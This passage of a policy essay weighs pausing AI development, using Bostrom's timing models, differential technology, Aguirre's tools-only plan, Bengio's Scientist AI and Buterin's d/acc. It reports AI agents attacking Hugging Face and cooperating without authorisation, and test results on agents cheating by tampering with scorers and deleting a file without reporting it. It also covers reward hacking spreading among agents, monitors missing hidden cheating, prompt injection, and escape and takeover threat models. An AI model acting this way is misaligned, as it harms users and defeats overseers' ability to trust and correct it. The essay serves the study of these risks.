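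The proposed measures help only if they would gain a useful amount of time. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable new model help build its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Their estimate generously assumes that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's trial version lasts 14 days and, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain two or three days.

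Those figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. But Lifland's estimates would have to be far too low for the waiting period to gain even one of the years Amodei thinks would be so valuable.

### When a pause would lead to a jump

Patel's worry about infrastructure is known as the overhang objection. Suppose a treaty forbids large training runs for three years, but factories keep making chips and the world's stock doubles every year. The first large run after the ban could use eight times as many chips as the last one before it. If researchers also made algorithms three times as efficient each year, each chip would accomplish 27 times as much, for a combined factor of 216. Progress that would have taken three years, with a new model to learn from every few months, might then take one year.

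Even with an overhang, AI is no more capable on any given date than it would have been without the pause. But developers gain three years with their old models and lose most of the time they would have had with intermediate ones, which are probably more useful to study. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the rest of the world misses the chance to get used to weaker systems.

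For the jump to happen, chips or algorithms have to keep improving, and the limits have to end suddenly. *AI pause will likely backfire* makes this objection. A commenter on the essay agrees that pausing and then removing every limit would be dangerous, but calls this a straw man because nobody proposes it. This is largely true. MIRI's treaty would restrict both chips and research, Plan A raises its ceiling in steps, and Sanders and Casar's bill replaces its pause with licences. But governments don't always end a policy as its designers intended. In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, a new administration lifted the limits.

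AI progress also depends on investors paying for chips. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy, who opposes a pause, predicts in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that a pause would frighten investors and bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding. Progress would then depend on the slow general improvement of computer chips, and the boom would be difficult to restart.

If this is right, the overhang would be small, but the pause would delay progress for far longer than its supporters planned. The objection that a pause would leave a dangerous stockpile of new chips therefore partly conflicts with the objection that it would stop anyone from buying them. Investors would have the most reason to keep building if they knew when the ban would end, so a ban with a fixed end date may produce a bigger overhang than one that lasts until some condition is met. Progress in algorithms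 is harder to hold back in either case, because the research needs much less money.

### Bostrom's case against waiting very long

Bostrom's paper asks how much delay would do more good than harm for people alive today. Soares and Yudkowsky called their book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", and he observes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity also faces wars, pandemics and whatever dangerous technologies come next. He concludes that the choice is between two risky paths, one with superintelligence and one without it.

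He therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is fine. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will eventually die. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

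This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that everyone gets these treatments if the launch doesn't kill everyone. A launch could also fail without killing everyone, for instance by leaving a few people in charge of everyone else.

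### Whether one year is worth it

The decision is more interesting when waiting is allowed to make the launch safer. A person who waits a year benefits from superintelligence only if she survives the year and the launch then goes well. Waiting improves her chances if

(1 − new risk) × (1 − yearly chance of death) > 1 − old risk.

Suppose that launching AGI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a person has a 0.7% chance of dying in the next year, close to the world average. If a year of safety work would lower the launch risk to 18%, her chance of a good outcome would rise from 80% to 0.82 × 0.993, or 81.4%, so she should wait. If it would lower the risk only to 19.7%, her chance would fall to 0.803 × 0.993, or 79.7%, so she should not wait. She would break even if the year's work lowered the risk to about 19.4%.

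The same calculation can be done for the whole world, where roughly 62 million people would die during the year. Lowering the risk by two percentage points would save an average of 160 million of the world's eight billion people, but lowering it by 0.3 points would save only 24 million.

If the safety research is any good, a year of it should be able to achieve the required reduction in risk of a little over half a percentage point. But people who are old or ill need a larger reduction to justify waiting. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should wait only if the risk from AGI would fall from 20% to about 11%. Bostrom says the same of the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He argues that society should accept a shorter delay if it gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off.

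Bostrom's own timing model extends this calculation over many years. The risk starts at *p* and falls by a fixed proportion each year, so that at 10% a year a risk of 20% becomes 18%, then 16.2%, and so on. With *r* as the corresponding continuous rate, *m*₀ as the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ as the rate afterwards (1/1,400), the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

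If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
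| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at an intermediate rate. If progress is quick, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, it usually isn't worth waiting for. Where the formula recommends waiting at all, the level of risk at which to launch depends on the rate of progress, not on the initial risk. That level is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 3% if it halves every year.

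Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual rate. He assumes a constant rate that gives the average person 40 more years, but most people's chance of dying is very low now and will rise later. His assumption therefore overstates the harm of waiting for the first few years. The fall in risk from 20% to 18%, which easily justified a year's wait at the actual death rate, only just breaks even at 2.5%.

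### Moving fast and then stopping

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant speed. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI is ready from the time when it is ready but not yet widely deployed. In the first period, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress then for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

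In many versions of this model, the best policy is a pause of a few months to a few years just before deployment. Speeding up AGI development can even be worthwhile if it brings the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Patel would presumably agree, since he also wants to save the pause for the systems that matter.

This advice treats deployment as the dangerous moment, and it depends on a finished but unreleased AGI staying contained while people examine it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also at that stage. If a more capable system could escape then, the most productive period for safety research would also be one of the most dangerous, and hurrying towards it would be a mistake.

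Bostrom also adds safety tests, so developers can respond to the results instead of choosing a date in advance. They begin by considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, and they test it again whenever safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. One pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, even before counting the safety work. But these tests are bad at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, since both systems usually pass. In most cases the best policy is still a short delay, and a longer one if the system keeps failing. This policy only works if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

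Better medicine could change all of these answers. Bostrom calculates that if people knew the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would add less to their risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Plan A's expert-level AIs might achieve something like this during the long pause. But systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make each year of waiting more dangerous.

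Bostrom doesn't think his models settle what governments should do, because nobody can simply choose a launch date and real pauses can backfire. An exemption for national security, for example, could move AI research into military projects with less oversight. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which would cover only the shortest of the pauses he recommends.

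### Very long lives and people not yet born

Not everyone would value 1,400 years at 35 times as much as 40. Suppose the woman in the one-year example thinks that life after a successful launch would be worth 100 ordinary years to her. Waiting for the risk to fall from 20% to 19.7% still lowers her chance of reaching that life by about a quarter of a percentage point, a loss worth three months of ordinary life. But she gains a year of ordinary life by waiting, so she should wait. Launching immediately becomes the better choice for her only if she values the long life at more than about 380 ordinary years.

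Bostrom tries several ways of giving distant years less weight. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 today, and the eight-month wait in the table grows to 2.6 years. But discounting also makes people impatient for a better life, so if life after superintelligence is twice as good as it is now, the best wait in the same case drops to zero.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70. This would favour much longer delays, because the young would have much to lose and nobody would gain much from living for centuries. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

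Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If everyone who might ever live counts, the deaths during a year's delay hardly affect the total, while extinction loses almost all of it. The one-year test then uses the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes instead of the yearly chance of death. If that chance is 0.1%, waiting a year for the risk to fall from 20% to 19.7% becomes worthwhile, because the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.803 × 0.999, or 80.2%, compared with 80% for launching now. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months, and people launch at a risk of just under 1%.

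Even then, the acceptable risk isn't zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always help, presumably because a selfish developer would respond by launching sooner.

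### Whether only people alive today should count

Bostrom made his name partly by arguing for the importance of people in the far future. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the "single-minded focus on people alive today" in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* very uncharacteristic. He also points out that under the paper's models, launching superintelligence can be the recommended choice even when the risk of doom is 95%. In a preface to his forum post of the paper, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the question from the perspective of future generations too, but had left this for later work "which might never get done". He recommended not fixating on the specific numbers.

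Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, which shows how much the restriction matters. His models therefore treat a 20% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a fifth of the population. Most people would think the first was worse, because it could destroy everything humans have made and prevent future generations from existing. The models' reasoning also seems to lead to implausible conclusions. For example, it implies that a medieval king should have used a potion that had a 90% chance of ending humanity and a 10% chance of making everyone young for a thousand years.

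Bostrom acknowledges that people care about others, such as their grandchildren, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because the young also care about the old. That accounts for affection for particular people who already exist, but not for the wish many of them have for humanity to continue after them.

In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against the underlying principle. Thornley claims that, all else being equal, we are required to create people who would enjoy good lives. If so, no view that counts only existing people can be right, and on many of the remaining views the prospect of happy future generations is a further reason to prevent extinction. Many people would reject such a strong requirement, but they could still think that the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of the deaths. Bostrom's models are most useful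 as a guide to what people alive today could gain from a quick launch, which is a great deal for the old and sick.

For anyone who does give weight to future generations, the worst mistake besides extinction would be a pause that never ended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worried in 2023 that a temporary pause could become indefinite, because calls for strict limits had grown as AI improved and would probably keep growing. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction and doubts there will be a better chance to develop it than now.

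In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds this fear hard to understand and compares those who hold it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as wonderful as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to trust the present generation with the decision more than later ones. Her argument is strongest against the idea that people would lose interest, and applies less to an international body in which one government can block the restart.

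## Which methods of building AI to favour

The value of a delay depends on what people build during it. A year spent on vaccines, secure software and ways of checking an AI's goals is worth more than a year that only postpones every technology, protective or dangerous, by twelve months. Bostrom calls trying to change the order in which technologies arrive "differential technological development".

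### Changing the order instead of the speed

Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002 because he didn't trust bans. He thought preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, and that for some technologies, such as nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first, so they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this means funding vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible.

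His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that the idea holds even if every feasible technology is inevitable. In a passage reprinted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that for any technology it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". He also points out a double standard among scientists, who often protest a budget cut by saying that somebody else will do the work anyway, but almost never turn down an increase on the same grounds.

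In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg defines the strategy by the relative timing of technologies and describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change a dangerous technology to make it safer, as alignment research does with AI. Defensive technologies protect people from the dangerous technology without changing it. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do in place of fossil fuels.

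None of this is the same as going slower or faster in general. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI able to escape human control is five years away and reliable ways of controlling it are six years away:

| Policy | Dangerous AI arrives in | Reliable control arrives in | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 years | 6 years | Danger, by 1 year |
| Everything at half speed | 10 years | 12 years | Danger, by 2 years |
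| Everything at double speed | 2.5 years | 3 years | Danger, by 6 months |
| Only capability research at half speed | 10 years | 6 years | Control, by 4 years |
| Only control research at double speed | 5 years | 3 years | Control, by 2 years |

If all technologies speed up or slow down equally, the dangerous ones still arrive before the protections against them, although a general slowdown would give governments longer to prepare. Pausing training while safety research continues can change that order, so it is a form of differential technological development. The table makes such a pause look somewhat better than it is, because safety researchers learn less when they have no new models to study.

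The strategy also requires coordination, which may be hard to achieve. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that an extra year before advanced AI might help even if nobody could delay nanotechnology or synthetic biology. The argument doesn't apply to a delay of centuries, because those other technologies would arrive in the meantime.

Before applying the principle, people have to decide which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among those to speed up, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Sandberg warns that the strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. He also gives an example of people misjudging even a specialised one. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev was studying surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let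 him publish it, and American engineers used it to help design a stealth bomber.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

A research project is worth favouring if it hastens protection more than it hastens danger. The estimate of danger has to include spillovers, such as rivals using the published results and investors responding to a better product. If somebody else would soon have done the same work, both the benefit and the harm are smaller than they look.

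Alignment research is hard to judge when it also makes models more useful. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use those predictions to train the first. Christiano and others developed the method as a step towards alignment. In 2022 OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. ChatGPT, which came out that November, used the same method and set off an investment boom.

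Suppose the work brought AGI forward by a year, mostly through the money it attracted, and brought forward by two years the methods that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. It then passes the test for misuse, but it probably fails for loss of control. People can reward good answers only if they can recognise them, so the method gets weaker as models overtake the people who judge them. It may have advanced the control of superintelligence by only a few months. If the idea was simple enough for another company to find within a year or two, the harm and the benefit are both smaller, by about the same amount.

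Other cases are easier to judge. Protecting a model's weights from theft passes the test because it doesn't make the model more capable. Training agents to work in teams fails because it makes them more useful and, according to OpenAI, led to the unauthorised cooperation in July.

### Building tools instead of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes forbidding AGI and building substitutes for it. He takes A-G-I to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers a system most dangerous when it is strong in all three. His proposal would still allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and models that only answer questions, which may be general and very intelligent but do nothing by themselves.

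To keep superintelligence out of reach, governments would set two limits on computing power. Training a model and producing its output could take no more than 10²⁷ operations in total. No system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, very roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the first limit in about four months. The speed limit is there because people can't supervise something that thinks far faster than they do. Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times their speed.

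The chips could enforce much of this. A chip can sign messages with a secret key, and no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working when a licence runs out.

Aguirre's limit on total computing power is loose. It is a hundred times the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause would begin and a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty, and nobody had trained a model that large when he proposed it in March 2025. The limit also becomes looser as algorithms improve, because the same computing power produces more capable models. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain he cites from image recognition, it would already have to be about a fifth as high to be as strict as it was then.

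Aguirre admits that such a blunt limit is unlikely to stop AGI unless governments set it quite low, so he relies on liability to do that. The companies that build and host a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and their executives could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then decide not to build AGI until they could make it safe. Licensing would come later because it takes longer to set up.

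*Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, describes narrow scientific models, general systems that only answer questions, and larger systems assembled from parts that humans can follow. The makers of any tool that acts by itself would have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure. The chapter expresses the hope that mathematical proofs about AI systems can eventually provide such guarantees.

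Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" this way, because scientists with good tools can do much of what AGI would do for medicine. He accepts that cures would take longer and considers this a real drawback. AlphaFold shows how valuable a narrow tool can be. The evidence on general systems is less encouraging. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that most AI systems kept humans closely involved, but the agents that later attacked Hugging Face did not. AI has become much better at proving theorems since he wrote, which should help with his guarantees. But someone still has to state in mathematical terms what a safe system may do in the world, which may be harder than proving the theorems.

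Aguirre's plan amounts to a pause on AGI as he defines it. He would allow AGI if people learned to control it and decided together that they wanted it. Other AI development would proceed under the plan, and he expects the industry to remain enormous.

### An AI that predicts and explains

Yoshua Bengio wants to train an AI that has no goals, which goes further than restricting how an AI pursues them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he explains why he doesn't trust instructions alone. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a list of things it must not do. If it can't easily reach the goal within the rules, it will look for a reading of them that lets it succeed, as a company's lawyers do with the law. A superintelligence would be better at this than any lawyer, and nobody knows how to write a list without loopholes.

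Bengio and his colleagues described their alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a non-profit organisation called LawZero to develop it. One part of the system produces theories that might explain the data and assigns each a probability. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory).

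For example, an AI agent proposes to run a program on a hospital's network, and Scientist AI has to estimate the chance of serious harm. Under a theory with a probability of 95%, the chance is 0.1%, and under a rival theory with a probability of 5%, it is 60%. The average weighted by these probabilities is about 3.1%, so if the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1%, Scientist AI blocks the program. A system that used only the more probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and let the program run.

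This calculation does not reward the system for making its predictions come true or for pleasing the person asking. Today's chatbots learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn to win people's approval. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its training data as something somebody said, which may or may not be true.

Users of Scientist AI would give up having an AI that acts on its own initiative. It wouldn't run a laboratory or a business, though it could suggest experiments to the people who do. Companies could also keep their agents and use Scientist AI to check each action before the agents take it, as in the hospital example.

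The argument for Scientist AI goes well beyond the evidence. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and it doesn't show that a system trained this way could keep up with the leading models. No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to estimate the probabilities, and its estimates might be worst in unfamiliar situations, where people most need them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal to favour safer designs over today's black-box models, acknowledged a lack of substantial evidence for the safer designs. It also warned of a "safety tax", because internet access and more computing power make an AI more capable and easier to sell.

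Building Scientist AI would not halt AGI as most people define it, because a system that answered questions better than human experts in every field would match people at most cognitive work, even if it never acted. That approach would halt AGI in Aguirre's sense, but only if nobody else built autonomous AGI.

### Defence without a central authority

Bengio's and Aguirre's plans need someone to stop others from building something more dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, looks for protection that doesn't depend on the right people being in charge. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. He calls his programme d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

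In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus in the year 2042. Pocket devices can detect it in the air, filters already clean most indoor spaces, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. The epidemic dies out because about 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, so nobody has to force the other 40% to do the same. Buterin also wants more secure software, and cryptography that lets people prove something about their data without revealing it. By the beginning of 2025, he could already point to progress on open-source vaccines and to the use of such cryptography in government identity schemes.

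Air filters help even when many buildings don't have them because a virus can't target the unprotected buildings, but an AI trying to spread could look for the least protected computers. Countries also lived with smog and the ozone hole for years before dealing with them, and they might not have that long to deal with a superintelligence.

Buterin takes seriously the related criticism that if AGI is three years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody has to slow down the dangerous technology too. He would start by making users liable for the harm their AI does, along with the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He might extend this to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over on its way to causing a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security. But it would also make victims liable for crimes committed against them.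 Hugging Face, for example, could have had to pay if the attack in July had led to a catastrophe.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's chips. He thinks a year of wartime effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

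Apart from this emergency pause, d/acc lets AI development continue, but it gives up a central authority that could step in if the defences failed. Buterin has since become more doubtful about slowing down. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that he considers attempts to slow AI hopeless. He still wants some common rules. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) includes international oversight among the safeguards he proposes, alongside distributed defences and wider access to models.

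### Whether tools would stay tools

Companies may turn their tools into agents because agents sell better. An assistant that drafts an email saves its user a few minutes, but one that handles all correspondence can replace an employee. The conversion also takes little work. A programmer can ask a purely predictive model which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have a computer carry out that action, then give the model the result and ask again. The combination behaves like an agent even though the model itself only makes predictions. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

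Aguirre's liability rules are meant to make companies pay for all the harm their agents cause, which might make tools more profitable than agents. This works for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people, and its shareholders would lose no more than the company was worth. Lawsuits also take years. Aguirre therefore wants executives to be personally liable and courts to be able to stop dangerous work before it does harm.

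Bengio's approach would leave agents on the market and have Scientist AI check them. That might work well as long as the checker is better at predicting harm than the agent is at disguising it. The approach gives companies less reason to break the rules, because they could keep selling agents.

Compute caps do little to enforce a tools-only policy, because the same model can run on the same chips as a tool or as an agent. Inspectors would have to find out how companies use their models, which is also one of the hardest parts of checking a joint slowdown. A tools-only policy therefore needs much of the same cooperation as a pause, though companies would give up less. Adding protective research is easier still. Sandberg points out that a useful project needs only one willing funder to start, while a ban can fail because a single developer misjudges the danger.

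### Whether any current method could control a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no current method would give anyone control of a superintelligence. In their view, it therefore makes no difference which of these methods is used or which company uses it.

Many different goals could make an AI behave well in training, and developers can't choose which one it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. This produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once they were clever enough. An AI trained to be helpful could similarly end up wanting something that goes together with helpfulness in training but not afterwards.

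A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep humans alive, since it could use the matter and energy that sustain them for something it wanted more. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose the resulting conflict. Developers couldn't learn from the mistake and correct it, just as engineers can't bring a space probe back for repairs after launch. They can only test an AI safely while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough.

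Aguirre largely agrees with them about superintelligence. He thinks a person would have about as much control over one as a fern would have over General Motors, and that having each generation of AI align the next wouldn't help. In his analogy, a young child who likes the fern could write instructions for looking after it for an older child, who would write some for a still older one, and so on up to the chief executive. But the company would meet the fern's needs only if its leaders happened to care about ferns.

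This is a good argument against assuming that the chain will hold, but it doesn't show that the chain must break. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of preserving the original aim, the aim survives all ten about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, that rises to about 90%. Careful work at each step would then matter a great deal, but it would matter much less if every step had the same hidden flaw, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

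The most direct reply to them is Amodei's view that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and study a model. The July attack provides evidence for both sides. The agents did keep to their boundary against manipulating people, so their training influenced how they behaved in a situation nobody had planned. But no theory could have let their developers predict which rules the agents would keep.

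Both sides can accept that careful training makes present models safer. They disagree about whether it would do the same for an AI that could take over. Experiments on weaker models can't completely settle this, but smaller increases in capability should make surprises less likely, which is one reason to combine better methods with a slowdown.

The choice of method is also very likely to make some difference. Suppose careless developers had a 5% chance of building superintelligence without killing everyone, and careful ones had a 10% chance. Letting either try would be reckless if a halt were possible. But if somebody was going to try anyway, choosing the careful developers would save, on average, 400 million of the people alive today. The choice would be irrelevant only if both chances were practically zero.

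Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the chances are tiny applies to methods like the current ones. Bengio agrees that nobody now knows how to control a superintelligence, and wants a massive scientific effort to find out. Aguirre leaves room for a very different kind of AI whose safety people could prove. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make humans smarter, to give them a better chance of solving the problem. Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation in 2002 among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. So even Yudkowsky and Soares favour some technologies over others, but they want AI development to stop while people work on the ones they favour.

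## Which developers should build AGI

Someone who distrusts every current method of building AI can still care who uses it. Many people who fear AGI explain their work at AI companies this way. AGI is coming anyway, they say, so better us than them. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI.
2. Builders differ in ways that affect the outcome.
3. Our taking part makes the outcome better.
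4. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race by more than it helps.

The first premise is most plausible when a single company asserts it, since its rivals are only months away, but humanity as a whole can't make the same claim. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that "this is technology that we are choosing to build".

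Even if AGI is coming, its date isn't fixed, so a company that brings it forward does some harm that it has to offset in other ways. Suppose AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if a particular company stays out. If the company takes part, it has a one in four chance of winning, and the risk falls to 20% if it wins. Its example also makes its rivals a little more careful, which lowers the risk to 28% if one of them wins. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 28% = 26%, four percentage points lower than if the company had stayed out.

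But your company also attracts investment and makes discoveries that others copy, so AGI arrives sooner. If each year of safety work would lower the risk by three points, your company does more harm than good once it brings AGI forward by more than 16 months. With an even chance of winning, it would lower the risk by six points, and the limit would rise to two years. If it is no safer than its rivals, it helps only by its example, and bringing AGI forward by six months cancels that benefit.

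These numbers are all invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a company can easily overestimate how careful it is, and in this example that mistake matters a great deal.

### How much the builders differ

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for models from most of the leading developers. One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

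| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers do seem to differ. But the developer is a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash both come from Google and are 55 points apart, which is more than the 50 points between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company can apparently improve a lot from one model to the next, and presumably it can get worse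 just as quickly. The smallest gaps may also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Developers can rank differently on a different test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

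A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone may not predict how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems, recurring in 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a developer whose agents are honest individually could still end up with a dishonest team.

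Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. A model that hid its cheating well would look more honest on such a test than it was.

None of these tests measures how a company would behave with a dangerous model and a rival close behind, which matters most to the argument. OpenAI's models had the best cheating scores in December, five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company may have fixed the problem, but the models behind the attack also had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells, so it may not have improved at all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, would look at lobbying instead. Axios reports that he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits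 in several states.

Promises are some evidence too, but companies can withdraw them. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI is much weaker, because Anthropic would be judging its own product and has a great deal to lose.

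People who make this argument most often have Anthropic in mind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and with having a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic could make AGI safe if that mainly takes competence and concern for the future, but things look grim whoever builds it if the problem is much harder.

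### The race to the top

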